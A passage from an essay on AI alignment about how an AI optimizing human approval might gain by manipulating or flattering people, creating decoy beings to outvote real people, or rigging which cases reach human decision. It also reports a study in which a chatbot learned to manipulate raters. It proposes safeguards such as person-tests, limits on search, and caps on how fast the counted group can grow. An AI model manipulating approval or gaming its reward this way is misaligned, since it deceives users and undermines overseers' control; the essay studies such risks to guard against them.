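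More recent work applies causal methods to language models, with a narrower aim. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, train a reward model to give the same score when irrelevant features of an answer change, and report that this reduces sycophancy and length bias. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) examines how users' aims affect the questions they ask and the answers they prefer. If everyone who cares most about helpfulness asks the same type of question, the data can't show what they would prefer when asking another type. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) recommends causal methods for preference learning more broadly. These methods may help a reward model measure people's judgements more accurately, but that alone doesn't remove what an AI can gain by changing those judgements.

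### Protecting people and counting their approval

A test for persons may have to identify both the beings that the AI must not harm and those whose approval counts. The same mistake can have very different consequences in these two uses.

In the 2008 essay *Nonperson Predicates*, Yudkowsky worries that an AI could model people in such detail that the models are themselves people. It might create trillions of them while testing its ideas, then delete those that made bad predictions. To prevent this, Yudkowsky wants a test that returns 1 for every person and either 0 or 1 for anything else, so a 0 guarantees that something is not a person. Several such tests can work together, because a 0 from any one of them is enough to rule something out as a person. A test that always returns 1 would meet the definition but never rule anything out, and Yudkowsky had no useful test to offer.

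A test that admits every chatbot it can't rule out as a person would be a bad way to decide whose approval counts. Suppose someone makes a million beings, each with a 2 per cent chance of being a person. Deleting them all would kill 20,000 people on average, and that is a good reason not to delete them. But if each one has a vote, together they can outvote a city of 900,000 people. Counting each vote as 2 per cent of a human's doesn't solve this, because their maker can produce more of them.

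Wrongly excluding real people from the count is also serious, especially when it repeatedly happens to the same groups, such as people without documents. But a test can't wrongly exclude more people than exist, whereas an optimizer can keep making decoys. The more cautious test would still protect people left out of the count.

A comment below Yudkowsky's essay makes a similar distinction for an AI that acts on what people would want on reflection. The commenter says the AI could use one definition for sentient beings and another for the people whose wishes it consults. Designers could in theory specify the second group by pointing to its members, without worrying much about borderline cases.

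The cautious test could still help protect the count if the AI were allowed to make only things that the test clears as non-persons. It could make mannequins, which would never be counted, but not contented beings that might be people. This would rule out the most troublesome decoys, the ones that deserve protection once they exist. However, the rule would be very restrictive until someone had a good test. The AI might have to avoid modelling its own users in detail, and developers might have to do without the most lifelike user simulators.

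### Making do with an imperfect test

A flawed test may be good enough if the AI considers only a few plans. Suppose one plan in 10,000 uses decoys, and those plans always score highest. An AI that considers ten random plans and picks the one with the highest score will choose one with decoys about 0.1 per cent of the time. If it considers 10,000 plans, the chance rises to 63 per cent, and with a million it is practically certain.

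In practice, it's hard to know how much searching is safe. Weak selection can become strong when developers repeat it. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained needed only a few rounds to learn manipulation. In each round it imitated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations, so three rounds are, very roughly, as selective as picking one conversation in 4,096. Williams and colleagues expect more powerful training methods to make the manipulation more effective.

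Developers can also limit how far ahead the AI plans, but Carroll and colleagues consider this only a partial remedy. It might prevent the AI from slowly working to change someone's values, but not from flattering them, because flattery can earn a good rating immediately. Weaker optimization also makes an AI less useful, so a company may be reluctant to accept it if its competitors don't.

Another option is for the AI to count only clear cases and leave doubtful ones to the people it already counts. Countries admit new citizens similarly, and human babies would raise few disputes. But the AI could rig the process by choosing which cases to raise, putting them to whichever group was likely to agree, or leaving a case unresolved when the doubt worked in its favor. Someone else would have to control the agenda. Until people reached a decision, the AI could protect a being whose status was in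 doubt without counting its approval.

Carroll and colleagues find faults in all eight of the objectives they compare but remain cautiously optimistic, because people generally find acceptable ways to help someone whose preferences are changing, even without an agreed theory of how to do it. The researchers suggest considering whether to build a system at all when no action is clearly good by every version of a person's preferences.

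Designers could also limit how quickly the group of people who count can change. Suppose the number of doubtful beings admitted each year could be at most 1 per cent of the group's current size. If every one of them were a decoy and the number of real people stayed the same, the decoys would need about 70 years to make up half the group. People would have time to notice and correct the mistake, unless the AI had persuaded them that the newcomers belonged.
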